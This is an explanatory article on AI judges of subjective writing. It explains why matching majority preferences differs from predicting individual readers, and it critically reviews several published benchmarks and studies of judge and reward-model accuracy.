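# AI judges of subjective writing: matching majority taste and missing individual readers

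## How a judge can match the majority and miss a reader

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores a text or picks the better of two. Developers use AI judges to compare chatbots, choose among drafts and produce feedback for training other models, largely because human readers are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". In the paper's pairwise format, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie.

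A developer can sometimes check a judge's verdict on code by running the code, but short stories have no such test, so human choices have to serve as the answer key. Usually, several people, called annotators, compare each pair of texts, and the option most of them choose becomes the majority label. A *consensus judge* gives one verdict for everyone, and its builders fit or test it against pooled choices like these. An accuracy of 80% on stories normally means that the judge picked the majority label for 80% of the pairs. *Individual accuracy* is instead the share of one named person's choices that the judge predicts correctly.

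A judge's rate of agreement with the majority can differ greatly from its rate of agreement with an individual reader, and much of the reason is arithmetic. Judges also have other faults. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4, the most consistent judge they tested, kept its verdict only 65% of the time. Fixing such faults would still leave the arithmetic problem described below.

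### What happens to the verdicts

Besides comparing models and building benchmarks, judges supply data for reward modelling, as He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, note. A reward model turns a text into a number. It learns from pairs with a marked winner, and either a person or an AI judge can do the marking. The standard form is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952 that is equivalent to the Elo ratings of chess players. Each text gets a score r, and the difference between two scores fixes the odds:

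probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 points gives 90%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

A second model then writes texts, the reward model scores them, and training makes texts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A KL penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting version. Developers can also skip the reward model and train the writing model directly on the texts the judge chose and rejected.

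The score r(A) does not depend on who is reading. If seven out of ten people choose A over B, the best fit scores A about 0.85 points higher for all ten. The three votes for B only make that lead smaller. If the developer reduces the votes to a majority label before training, even that effect is lost, because a 6–4 split and a 9–1 split get the same label.

### Ten readers and three pairs

In a hypothetical example, ten readers each choose between two texts in three different pairs. Text A is the more popular one in each pair, and a perfect consensus judge always picks it.

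| Pair | Readers for A | Readers for B | Judge against the majority label | Readers the judge matches | Chance that two random readers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | correct | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | correct | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | correct | 60% | 52% |
| Average | | | 100% | 73% | 64% |

The judge agrees with the majority 100% of the time and with individual readers 73% of the time. No other set of fixed verdicts would agree with individual readers more often, because switching any verdict would match fewer readers.

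The average also hides how the misses are spread across readers. There are eight misses: one on the first pair, three on the second and four on the third. If they fall on eight different readers, the judge matches every reader on at least two of the three pairs. But the same table could also come from a group in which the lone dissenter on the first pair dissents on the other two as well, and for that reader the judge scores 0%.

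Real data suggest that errors fall unevenly across readers. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examined models that try to predict each annotator's own labels instead of a pooled label. Their errors grew as an annotator differed more from the others, and this difference predicted error far better than the amount of training data about the annotator did. So the people whom the majority label misrepresents are also harder to predict for models designed to represent them.

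Scoring a system against individuals can also change how well it appears to perform. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes an earlier method, "disagreement deconvolution", which compares a classifier's output with each annotator's stable opinion. On some tasks, the same classifiers' reported performance dropped drastically when they were scored this way.

### The limit for a judge that does not know the reader

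To generalise the example, let p = ½ + s be the share of readers who prefer the more popular text in a pair, where s measures how lopsided the preference is. The best single verdict matches ½ + s of the readers. Two readers drawn at random agree if both choose the popular text or both choose the other, which has probability p² + (1 − p)², or ½ + 2s². *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives an equivalent expression: two independent annotators disagree (1 − μ²)/2 of the time, where μ = 2s is the average direction of preference.

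Now average over many pairs and call the average agreement between two random readers P. The average of s can never exceed the square root of the average of s². Therefore

average individual accuracy ≤ ½ + √((P − ½)/2)

If two readers agree 57% of the time, a judge that isn't told whose choice it is predicting can match individual readers at most about 69% of the time on average. If they agree 80% of the time, the limit is about 89%. The judge reaches the limit only if readers split in the same proportion on every pair of texts. The ten readers above agree 64% of the time (P = 0.64), so the limit is 76%, and the perfect consensus judge gets 73%.

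This calculation was made for this report and holds only for two-way choices. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) gives a related bound. The average annotator's accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement between annotators, provided that annotators tend to be right on the same items. For two-way choices, that bound is looser, at about 75% and 89% for the same two values of P.

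The two random readers have to be drawn independently, so the same person may be drawn twice. This hardly matters among thousands of readers, but it does among ten. Counting only pairs of different people lowers P from 0.64 to 0.60, which puts the "limit" at 72%, below the judge's 73%. If the ten are a sample from a larger public, 0.60 is the right estimate of that public's agreement, but then the 73% is too high, because the same ten votes both set the majority label and tested it.

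The algebra also gives a floor. A perfect consensus judge matches the average reader at least P of the time, so it agrees with people at least as often as they agree with one another. Leaving out ties, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed among themselves 81% of the time. They counted agreement between randomly chosen individuals, so the 85% is an average individual accuracy, and they read it as a sign that GPT-4 sides with the majority. This is consistent with the algebra, since a perfect consensus judge would score between 81% and 89% when P = 0.81. But a good consensus judge can beat human agreement without telling one expert's preferences from another's, so the result is no evidence that GPT-4 could do so.

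The less readers agree, the less often a judge can match individual readers by siding with the majority. In a test of which of two arguments is more persuasive, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that two annotators agreed 56.0% of the time, and that an average of 65.2% of annotators sided with the majority. The AI judge picked the majority's argument 72.0% of the time. Even if it had always done so, it would have matched individual annotators only about 65% of the time.

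### Agreement corrected for chance

Papers often report agreement in a form that hides P. Two people who flip coins agree on half of all two-way choices, so raw agreement of 57% is less impressive than it sounds. Kappa, usually written κ, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and rescales the rest:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. For balanced two-way choices, where each answer comes up half the time, chance agreement is ½ and the formula reduces to P = ½ + κ/2. Researchers can easily balance pairwise tests by shuffling which text appears as A. The limit from the previous section then becomes (1 + √κ)/2.

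Agreement of 80% thus corresponds to a κ of 0.6, and 57% to a κ of 0.14. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) measured roughly that second level of agreement among sixty readers of short creative texts, though the comparison is inexact because their readers could also answer "unsure". Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that handles missing answers and ordered ratings.

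Low alpha values are normal for judgments of taste. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured alpha on twenty annotated datasets, and most of those that recorded preferences between AI-generated outputs were below 0.2. It advises against testing whether a model can replace human annotators below that level, because there may be too little shared signal to preserve. For balanced two-way choices, an alpha of 0.2 means that two readers agree about 60% of the time, which limits a judge that knows nothing about the individual reader to about 72% accuracy. The paper also notes that individual people disagree with the majority label, so even a person would score below 100%, by an amount that depends on the task. A judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the ceiling for that task.

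### Why the majority is easier to predict, even when tastes are the same

A gap between majority accuracy and individual accuracy does not by itself prove that readers have different tastes.

In an imaginary group, all readers have the same taste, but they are tired or nearly indifferent often enough that each picks the text they really prefer only 70% of the time. A judge that knows this taste perfectly scores 70% against one reader's choices, because the other 30% are unpredictable slips. The same judge scores 78% against the majority of three of these readers and 90% against the majority of nine. Independent slips cancel out when votes are pooled, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem, so the majority label reflects the shared taste more reliably than any single reader's choice does. This group has no *minority taste*, meaning a preference that some readers hold consistently against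 the majority label.

The errors do have to be independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) pooled nine AI judges, each right about 68% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right only 72.0% of the time because the judges tended to make mistakes on the same items. People may share fewer mistakes than models do, but they also have trouble with the same texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three human coders, crowd workers and thirteen language models classify political texts from fourteen published studies. Disagreement within each group was concentrated on the texts that divided the other groups. They attribute this to ambiguity in the texts and in the coding rules. Clearer rules did raise agreement, but readers asked which of two stories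 they prefer have no such rules to follow.

Pooled votes cannot show whether readers have stable but different tastes or choose inconsistently. If a pair splits 70–30, every reader might lean towards A and pick it seven times in ten, or seven readers in ten might always want A and the rest always want B. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous two-way votes look the same in both cases, however many one collects, and that they also can't reveal whether some readers had no preference and chose only because the form required it. A judge that knows nothing about the individual reader matches 70% of votes in either case by always picking A. Knowing the reader could raise that to 100% if tastes are stable, but would add nothing if the split is pure noise.

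### Three questions that need three tests

Agreement with the majority is the easiest thing to measure about a judge, and developers measure it most. Omar and colleagues test for it by replacing one human in a panel of three with the model and checking whether the panel's disagreement rises by more than a small margin, 10% by default. They acknowledge that this test can favor the majority. In their simulations with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, each with its own right answers, a model that followed the larger group passed at high rates, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. If the smaller group matters, they suggest running the test within each group, or failing a model that makes the panel agree more than an all-human panel would.

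As He and colleagues point out, matching the consensus does not guarantee that a judge faithfully simulates any individual evaluator. Testing whether it matches a particular person requires enough of that person's own choices, unseen by the judge, to tell skill from luck. An average over many people can't show this, as the ten readers showed.

A judge's accuracy, whether measured against the majority or against one reader, doesn't show whether a model trained on that judge will write what the reader likes. Suppose seven readers in ten prefer plain prose and three prefer ornate prose. A judge that follows the majority matches 70% of them, but a model that learns to produce whatever the judge scores highest may write plain prose every time. Conversely, a reader may repeatedly disagree with the judge about which of two texts is better, yet like both texts each time and be content with what the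 trained model writes. To find out whether the model serves a particular reader, someone has to show that reader the model's own writing.

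## Tests of AI judges against the majority and against single readers

An AI judge can match the average opinion of a crowd more closely than most members of the crowd do. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) found this for GPT-4, on a question of safety rather than taste. The study used a public dataset of 350 conversations with LaMDA, a Google chatbot. Each of 112 crowd workers had rated the safety of every conversation, and a conversation's average rating was the share of workers who marked it unsafe.

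GPT-4's safe-or-unsafe verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with this average, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The median worker scored 0.51, and GPT-4 scored higher than about four in five workers. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.58, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than the median worker.

Several workers together still predicted the crowd's ratings better than GPT-4 did. The average of three random workers correlated at 0.72 with the whole crowd, and when Movva and colleagues split the 112 workers into random halves, the halves' averages correlated at 0.95. The crowd was so consistent that noise in the human ratings can't explain GPT-4's disagreements with it, which followed a pattern. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most workers had marked unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on medicine, law, money or relationships. It was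 stricter than the workers about stereotypes and neutral replies to hateful remarks.

GPT-4 matched the crowd's average rating better than four in five workers did, but the published figures suggest that it predicted any single worker's ratings only weakly. If single workers correlate with the crowd's average at about 0.51, two of them correlate with each other at only about 0.26 (0.51 squared). GPT-4, which correlates with the crowd's average at 0.59, correlates with a single worker at about 0.30 (0.59 × 0.51). These estimates are this reference's own and assume that all workers' ratings vary equally. The same method predicts a correlation of 0.72 between the average of three workers and the crowd's average, which is the value that Movva and colleagues measured.

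Race and gender did little to explain which workers GPT-4 agreed with. Its correlations with individual workers often varied as much within a race-and-gender group as across the whole pool, and the dataset was too small to show whether GPT-4 favored any group. Movva and colleagues also described the rating task to GPT-4 and asked it which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe. Its answers barely correlated with the real differences.

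### Sixty readers of short literary texts

Safety raters work from a list of criteria, but Chung and colleagues tested AI judges on literary taste, comparing them with individual readers' choices and with majority labels from the same readers. They hired sixty readers on the freelance site Upwork and paid each $100 for a task of two to five hours. Readers first gave their stated preferences in a survey about their habits, favorite genres and the qualities they value in a text. They then showed their revealed preferences by reading 100 pairs of texts of about 150 words and picking the one they liked better in each pair, or "unsure".

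The human texts came from Project Gutenberg novels, previews of modern Kindle fiction, a Reddit forum for amateur stories, published poems and a workshop for experienced writers. In 600 of the 2,000 pairs, a human wrote one text and Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 wrote the other. Three people read each set of 100 pairs, so every majority label comes from at most three votes.

Kappa averaged 0.14 across the twenty sets but ranged from −0.02 to 0.38. For balanced two-way choices, two readers would agree about half the time in the lowest set and 69% of the time in the highest. With three readers per set, some of this range must be due to chance.

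The readers did share some tastes. Only six of the sixty preferred the human texts to the AI ones overall, though the human texts were random cuts from longer works, which probably put them at a disadvantage. The majority tended to prefer texts with suspense, themes of identity and vivid sensory detail, and to dislike repetition and sentence fragments.

To describe individual tastes, Chung and colleagues had a language model score every text on thirteen such qualities, then fitted weights to each reader's choices. Most readers had mild preferences, which varied from reader to reader. A few had strong ones, including one reader with an extreme preference for dialogue. As a check, they described the difference between a chosen and a rejected text to new people, who correctly identified the chosen text 90% of the time. This shows that the scores describe a pair of texts well, but not that a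 reader's weights would come out the same on another hundred pairs.

### What prompted models could predict

Chung and colleagues prompted two models from spring 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Given five of a reader's earlier choices, the models correctly predicted that reader's other choices about 55–56% of the time. Picking the five examples for their similarity to the test pairs didn't help. A written profile of the reader raised o4-mini's accuracy to 61.4%. GPT-4o-mini produced the profile from ninety choices, using a method called SynthesizeMe.

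The same models did better at predicting the majority label. With no examples, o4-mini roughly matched the best trained model, which scored 67.7%. Every prompted model scored higher on the majority label than the best prompted model did on individual readers.

Chung and colleagues suggest that language models predict pooled taste better because their training used pooled preferences. That may be true, but majority voting alone would produce much of the gap. If any two of the three readers agree 57% of the time, all three agree on a little over a third of the pairs and split 2–1 on the rest. A judge that picks the majority label 67.7% of the time, with the same accuracy on both kinds of pair, then matches individual readers' votes about 60% of the time. It matches them somewhat more often if it does better on the unanimous pairs, which seems likely.

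That 60% is the reference's own estimate, and it ignores "unsure" answers. It replaces a missing baseline, since the tests on individuals always gave the prompted model some information about the reader. The profile's 61.4% (±1.8 points) is not clearly better than this estimate, and the five examples seem to have made the predictions worse than a general guess about what people like. Examples also lowered the models' accuracy on the majority label.

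This was a hard test of learning from examples, because the model saw only five pairs and had to judge roughly ten new ones in a single reply. It could also answer "unsure", and if those answers counted as misses, the scores are slightly too low. Newer models may learn more from the same examples. Their baseline should be the 60% estimate recalculated with their own accuracy on the majority label in place of 67.7%.

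### What the readers' stated tastes added

Next, Chung and colleagues gave the models each reader's survey answers and demographic details. The table compares the results on new pairs from the same readers. Some values for models without survey answers come from adding or subtracting the differences the paper reports.

| Model and method | Without survey answers | With survey answers |
|---|---|---|
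| o4-mini, no examples | not tested | 61.4% |
| o4-mini, five random examples | 56.5% | 59.2% |
| o4-mini, five similar examples | 55.5% | 59.2% |
| o4-mini, written profile | 61.4% | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no examples | not tested | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, five random examples | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Logistic regression | 62.4% | 55.1% |
| Small neural network | 71.2% | 58.9% |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 75.7% | 54.4% |

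The prompted models scored higher with survey answers than with five examples, and adding the examples to the survey answers lowered their scores by about two points. But even the best result, 61.4%, is close to what o4-mini should score with no knowledge of the reader. The survey may well contain useful information, such as that someone reads only thrillers, but these scores are little evidence that the models could use it.

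The last three rows don't isolate the effect of the survey answers, because the models also learned from different sets of readers. Each model without survey answers learned from one reader's choices, while the model with them learned from nearly all the readers at once and had to use the survey to tell them apart. It mostly failed to do so, and the fine-tuned model performed close to chance.

Chung and colleagues did better with an unusual design. They trained a small network to turn a reader's survey answers into the weights of a simple linear predictor, which scored 62.4% on new pairs from readers in its training data and 63.4% on readers whose choices it had never seen. They call the result surprising, but the predictor starts from a set of weights common to all readers, and the survey supplies only a correction, scaled down to a tenth. The predictor may have done well mainly by learning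 what readers have in common, which would also explain why it did no worse on new readers.

### The model trained on one reader

The paper's main result is much stronger than those above. A model trained on one reader's choices reached 75.8% (75.7% in the results table), against 67.7% for the same kind of model trained on majority labels. Chung and colleagues conclude that pooled taste is harder to model than personal taste, although the results from the prompted models suggest the opposite.

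The model was ModernBERT-large, a network that reads text and was trained here to give each snippet a score. For each reader, Chung and colleagues divided the 100 pairs into ten groups of ten, trained on nine groups and tested on the tenth. They repeated this until every group had served as the test, which took 600 training runs for the sixty readers. Splitting the data this way is standard practice, but they also used the test pairs to choose among results. Each run made ten passes through the training data, known as epochs. They measured accuracy on the ten test pairs after every epoch, then "picked the results with the best test accuracy".

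Choosing the epoch this way makes luck look like skill. A model that learns nothing and flips a coin for each of the ten test pairs gets five right on average. If it tries ten times independently and keeps only its best round, that round has at least seven right answers 85% of the time and at least eight 43% of the time, and its average score is **74%**. Averaging over 600 runs doesn't help, since every run has the same upward bias. This calculation is the reference's, not the paper's. Leaving out "unsure" answers shrinks some tests to nine pairs or fewer, and with nine pairs the best round averages 75%.

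This illustration overstates the bias, because a real model changes only gradually from one epoch to the next and its ten scores are not independent tries. Still, a few independent tries would be enough to produce the headline figure, which lies between 75% and 77%. A model whose true accuracy is 62% scores 75% on average if someone keeps the best of three independent rounds on ten pairs, and 77% with the best of four.

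The 62% figure comes from the per-reader logistic regression, a linear predictor that used fixed numerical summaries of the texts. It had the same ninety training choices per reader, but nobody used the test pairs to pick its best epoch. The paper's table lists 55.1% for the version with survey answers, 7.3 points below the single-reader version, which puts the latter at 62.4%. The small neural network's 71.2% doesn't independently support the headline result, because Chung and colleagues also checked that network on the test pairs ten times and kept the best score.

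Part of the gap between 62% and 76% could be a real gain, because ModernBERT can learn patterns that a linear predictor can't. But the reported numbers don't separate that gain from the selection effect.

The same problem affects the claim that fifteen choices are enough for a decent personal model. With that little data, the fine-tuned model scored about 70%, which is lower than the coin's best score in ten independent tries. Accuracy rose with more data for both the fine-tuned model and the logistic regression, so models can learn something from a reader's choices. But more data also gives the fine-tuned model more training steps per epoch. Its scores may therefore vary more from one epoch to the next, in which case selecting the best one would raise its reported accuracy more.

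The comparison with the majority model also favors the personal models. Ten-fold testing on 2,000 pairs leaves about 200 pairs in each test, and the best of ten rounds of random guessing at that size averages only 55%. Picking the best result could therefore add over twenty points to a personal model that does no better than chance, but only about five to a majority model that does no better than chance.

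With agreement between readers at a kappa of 0.14, even a judge that always picked the text a large public would prefer would match the majority of three random readers at most about 77% of the time, because three votes often go against the wider preference. Chung and colleagues mention that labels from different trios may contradict each other. Against that ceiling, the score of 67.7% looks fairly good. The finding that personal taste is easier to predict than pooled taste isn't established.

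### What a clean score above the limit would prove

At these readers' mean kappa of 0.14, the limit for a judge that doesn't know the reader is about 69%. The kappa is an estimate from twenty small groups, so allowing two standard errors either way puts the limit between 65% and 72%.

An untainted score of 75.7% would be above that whole range. No single set of verdicts could produce it, so the model would have to have learned something about the particular reader. It would also refute the idea that all readers share one taste and depart from it only by accident.

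Predicting a reader's choices correctly would not show what the model had learned, because a reader who always prefers the shorter text is as predictable as one with a developed taste for irony. It also would not show that the preference lasts, since each reader made all 100 choices for the same paid task.

The logistic regression's 62.4% is below the limit, so it is much weaker evidence. A predictor trained only on one reader's choices can still learn preferences that nearly all readers share. For example, 54 of the sixty readers didn't prefer the human-written texts to the AI-written ones. The 62.4% is also close to the 60% estimated for a general judge and the 63.4% that the survey-based predictor achieved on strangers.

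Chung and colleagues' data would support a better test. Three people read each set of pairs, so a researcher can train a model on one reader's judgments and score it on held-out pairs against all three. If the model predicts that reader no better than the other two, it has learned shared taste. To fix the selection problem, the researcher would choose the number of epochs in advance, or by using some of the ninety training pairs, and then score the model on the test pairs only once.

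### Judges on answers that divide people

Three votes per pair are weak evidence of how evenly a larger public would split. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 votes per pair in *Artificial Hivemind*. The paper is mainly about how similar different models' outputs are, but its fourth section tests judges and reward models on open-ended requests such as "write a metaphor about time". For fifty requests, people rated 750 single answers from 1 to 5 and compared 500 pairs of answers, with 25 people for each item and 31,250 annotations in all.

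Jiang and colleagues compared these ratings with three kinds of automatic score. They prompted GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) and Prometheus, a model built for judging, to grade the answers. They ran six reward models that ranked high on a public leaderboard. They also computed each answer's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, under 56 ordinary language models. They then tested how well the difference between two answers' scores followed the average human preference, and whether the match got worse on difficult pairs.

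They chose the difficult pairs in two ways. For pairs of *similar quality*, they ranked all 500 by how many people had called the two answers about equal, and kept between 95% and 60% of them, starting from the most similar. For *disputed* pairs, they computed

disagreement = 1 − (larger camp + ½ × ties) / all votes

and again kept the top 95% to 60%. The table gives correlations for five of the scorers. Its last column is not from the paper, and the text below explains it.

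| Scorer | All 500 pairs | 60% most similar | 65% most disputed | Disputed pairs, expected from narrower range alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge, overall quality | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Tülu 3 8B reward model | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B reward model | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

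In the first column, GPT-4o matched the average of 25 people only weakly, and less closely than a small language model's perplexity did. On disputed pairs, its verdicts had almost no relation to the average preference. Jiang and colleagues found similar drops in agreement for judges, reward models and perplexities, which they attribute to training data in which annotators mostly agree or one answer is clearly better.

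But a correlation also falls when the scores it has to explain are closer together. Height predicts skill at basketball quite well in the general population and much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. The disagreement formula creates this situation by construction. With a little algebra it becomes

disagreement = ½ − |votes for 1 − votes for 2| / (2 × all votes)

so it measures only how close the net vote is to zero. A pair that all 25 people call a tie counts as maximally disputed, although nobody disagreed about it. Keeping the most disputed pairs therefore means discarding the pairs with a clear winner, which are the pairs that a judge can most easily get right.

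The size of this effect can be estimated. If r is the correlation on all pairs and u is the share of the original spread in human scores that remains, a judge whose errors stay the same size should show

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the net votes follow a bell curve, the middle 65% of pairs keeps about half of the spread (u ≈ 0.51). The last column of the table uses this value in the formula. These estimates are rough because the net votes may not follow a bell curve, strong and weak preferences both count as one vote here, and the formula is for Pearson correlations. The paper's tables give Spearman correlations, which compare ranks, though they are labeled Pearson in its main text.

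On this estimate, the narrower range explains most of the fall in correlation for the Tülu and INF-ORM reward models, and it predicts a larger fall than the one observed for Llama's perplexity. GPT-4o and Skywork fell further than expected, but both differences are under two standard errors, since a correlation over 325 pairs has a standard error of about 0.055. The human averages are also less reliable on these pairs. If a large public is evenly divided and nobody calls a tie, 25 random votes will split 15–10 or more unevenly about 42% of the time, and no judge could predict which side will get more votes.

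Jiang and colleagues report that other ways of selecting the pairs gave consistent results. But any method that picks pairs with similar human scores narrows the range of scores, so agreement between such methods doesn't rule out an effect of that narrowing. Their tests on single answers have the same weakness. They defined similar quality by dropping answers with unusually high or low scores, and disagreement by how evenly the 25 ratings were spread over the five grades. Widely spread ratings tend to average near the middle of the scale. Some of these subsets were also tiny, with only 15 of the 750 answers in the most disputed 2%.

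The study therefore gives good evidence that the judges and reward models of 2024 matched average preferences poorly on open-ended requests, and weaker evidence that disagreement itself makes them less accurate. It doesn't measure how well they predict any one person, since every comparison is with an average. When readers split 13–12 on a pair of responses, a judge disagrees with 12 or 13 of them, about half, whichever response it picks.

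A score on such a pair matters more in training than in prediction. Jiang and colleagues worry that a reward model may give clearly different scores to two answers that people value equally on average. A model trained on those scores would learn to prefer one answer, even though readers as a group have no preference.

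## The case for judging by shared taste

A developer may have to give a single verdict even when readers are almost evenly split. A company releases a model with one default style, a leaderboard ranks all models on one scale, and a new user has no past choices for a judge to learn from. In each case, the majority's pick is the verdict that matches the most readers.

### Why pool readers' choices

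Pooling votes cancels out carelessness and passing moods, as long as these affect readers independently. Zheng and colleagues found signs of such errors. When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, they showed the expert GPT-4's verdict and asked whether it was reasonable. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. A vote that someone gives up so easily probably didn't reflect a firm taste, although some experts may have deferred to a confident explanation.

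Pooled data is also far more plentiful than data from any one reader. Chung and colleagues' readers supplied 100 pairs each, while a public forum can supply tens of thousands. A model that learns from one reader's few choices also learns that reader's mistakes. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes reward models that adapt to individual users, acknowledges that a model trained only on one person's feedback may overfit to earlier judgments and amplify extreme preferences.

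Defenders of a shared standard also say that people like many of the same things. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1982 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile in which experts largely agreed when they ranked poetry and prose. The paper's first version (Fein and colleagues, 2025) also cited the similar reading lists of creative-writing degrees.

However, a large panel's average ratings can be very reliable even when its members often disagree, as with Movva and colleagues' safety raters. A figure for expert agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it compares individual experts or panel averages.

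A single standard is also easier to check. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, sets out this argument before answering it. Shared standards let users expect consistent behavior and let outsiders hold developers to account, while auditors would struggle to track billions of models that all behave differently. Similarly, anyone can run a single judge on a fixed set of pairs and publish its accuracy. Scores for two models are comparable if they come from that judge, but not if they come from two readers' personal judges.

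Critics of personalization also raise concerns about wider social harms. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that personalization may mainly benefit people with technical skills. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) warns that it could reinforce people's biases and narrow the information they see.

Gârbacea proposes personalizing models within limits. They would treat facts, safety and harm to others the same way for everyone, but adapt style, tone and length to the user. Gârbacea thus accepts much of the argument for shared standards in factual answers, but leaves many of the qualities that separate two good stories to personal taste. For fiction, the main arguments for a single standard are comparability, the amount of data and the need for a default.

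### A standard built from upvotes

Fein and colleagues built their standard from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. They paired stories that answered the same prompt and labeled the one with more upvotes the winner.

They then tried to remove pairs in which the upvotes might reflect something other than preference. Both stories needed at least ten upvotes, and the counts had to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later post, because an older story has had more time to collect votes. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers dropped pairs until the shorter story won half the time. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 newer test pairs.

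The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner 73% of the time. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and two DeepSeek models scored 70–71%, while the smallest open models scored 58–60%. Two reward models that Fein and colleagues trained on their own pairs reached 78%. Training a model to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered accuracy to 72%.

These scores support the claim that a judge can learn a crowd's taste. How close they come to the ceiling is unknown, because no second Reddit crowd voted on the same stories.

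### What an upvote counts

A reader who upvoted the winner may never have seen the loser, so a label shows which story got more upvotes, possibly from different people. The votes aren't independent, because Reddit tends to show popular replies first, which helps an early lead grow. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that social dynamics, posting time and an author's reputation can affect upvotes.

Some labels also rest on small differences, such as when a story with 14 upvotes counts as better than one with 10. If two equally good stories each attract about 12 upvotes at random, their totals will differ by about four on average.

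The labels also reflect the taste of one forum's users. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winning stories often had a twist or surprising humor, while many of the losing ones felt dry. They also fitted a simple linear model to 32 automatically discovered story features, and it correctly predicted the winner in 61.2% of held-out pairs. The model gave positive weight to a protagonist's inner thoughts and witty or darkly funny dialogue, and negative weight to sustained first-person narration and long passages of world-building. Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged, and the paper's 2025 version describes the labels as the "consensus preferences of these groups".

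To test their reward model on new stories, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. For each prompt, 46 British and American crowd workers compared the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest, with 10–13 people judging each pair. The workers chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time. In the 2025 version of the paper, Fein and colleagues also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance in this test.

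With one pair per prompt, that makes about 460 votes, so 56.4% is probably a real effect. It isn't directly comparable with the 78%, because it counts individual votes rather than pooled ones. If every pair had split 56–44 for the story the reward model preferred, a majority of eleven workers would have chosen that story in about two-thirds of pairs. That is still modest for a comparison of the best and worst of 64 stories, although stories from the same two models may be more alike than stories by different people.

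The reward model did worse on most existing writing tests. On five sets of pairs, mostly edited AI drafts, it scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four.

### Pairs without obvious mistakes

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tested judges on pairs of texts without obvious mistakes. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-written texts, from poems and fiction to marketing emails. They removed texts with serious errors, then had three trained annotators score each remaining text from 0 to 3, mainly for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

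The pairs are less well matched for length than this suggests. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians are closer, at 962 and 792.

Four standard reward models, which output only a score, averaged 52.7% on this test. Fourteen prompted language models averaged 53.9%, and random guessing would get 50%. The reward models' average may include a copying error, since two of the models have the same English score overall and in seven of the eight genres. Leaving out one of these two results would raise the average only to 53.5%.

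Ying and colleagues contrast these averages with 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning first, but that is the English score of only one such model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, and two other reward models of the same type scored between 50% and 63%. Reasoning didn't reliably help the prompted judges either. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 48.1% in English. Still, the 81.8% score shows that a model can predict the labels quite well, so label noise can't explain why most of the others failed.

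The judges' scores also varied widely around the averages near 50%. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 68.7% in English. On the 600 Chinese pairs, o3 scored 42.0%, about four standard errors below chance, so it tended to pick the texts that the annotators liked less.

Accuracy also varied between genres, but the abstract's range of 18.2% to 81.8% is weak evidence of this. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, where the percentages imply only eleven pairs, so one model got two right and another got nine. If 21 models had guessed at random on those pairs, one or two would probably have got at most two right or at least nine.

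Genres with more pairs give better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2% on Chinese fiction but 44.9% on Chinese promotional writing, based on 172 and 118 pairs respectively, as inferred from the percentages. A single accuracy figure for "writing" can combine good agreement in one genre with agreement no better than chance in another.

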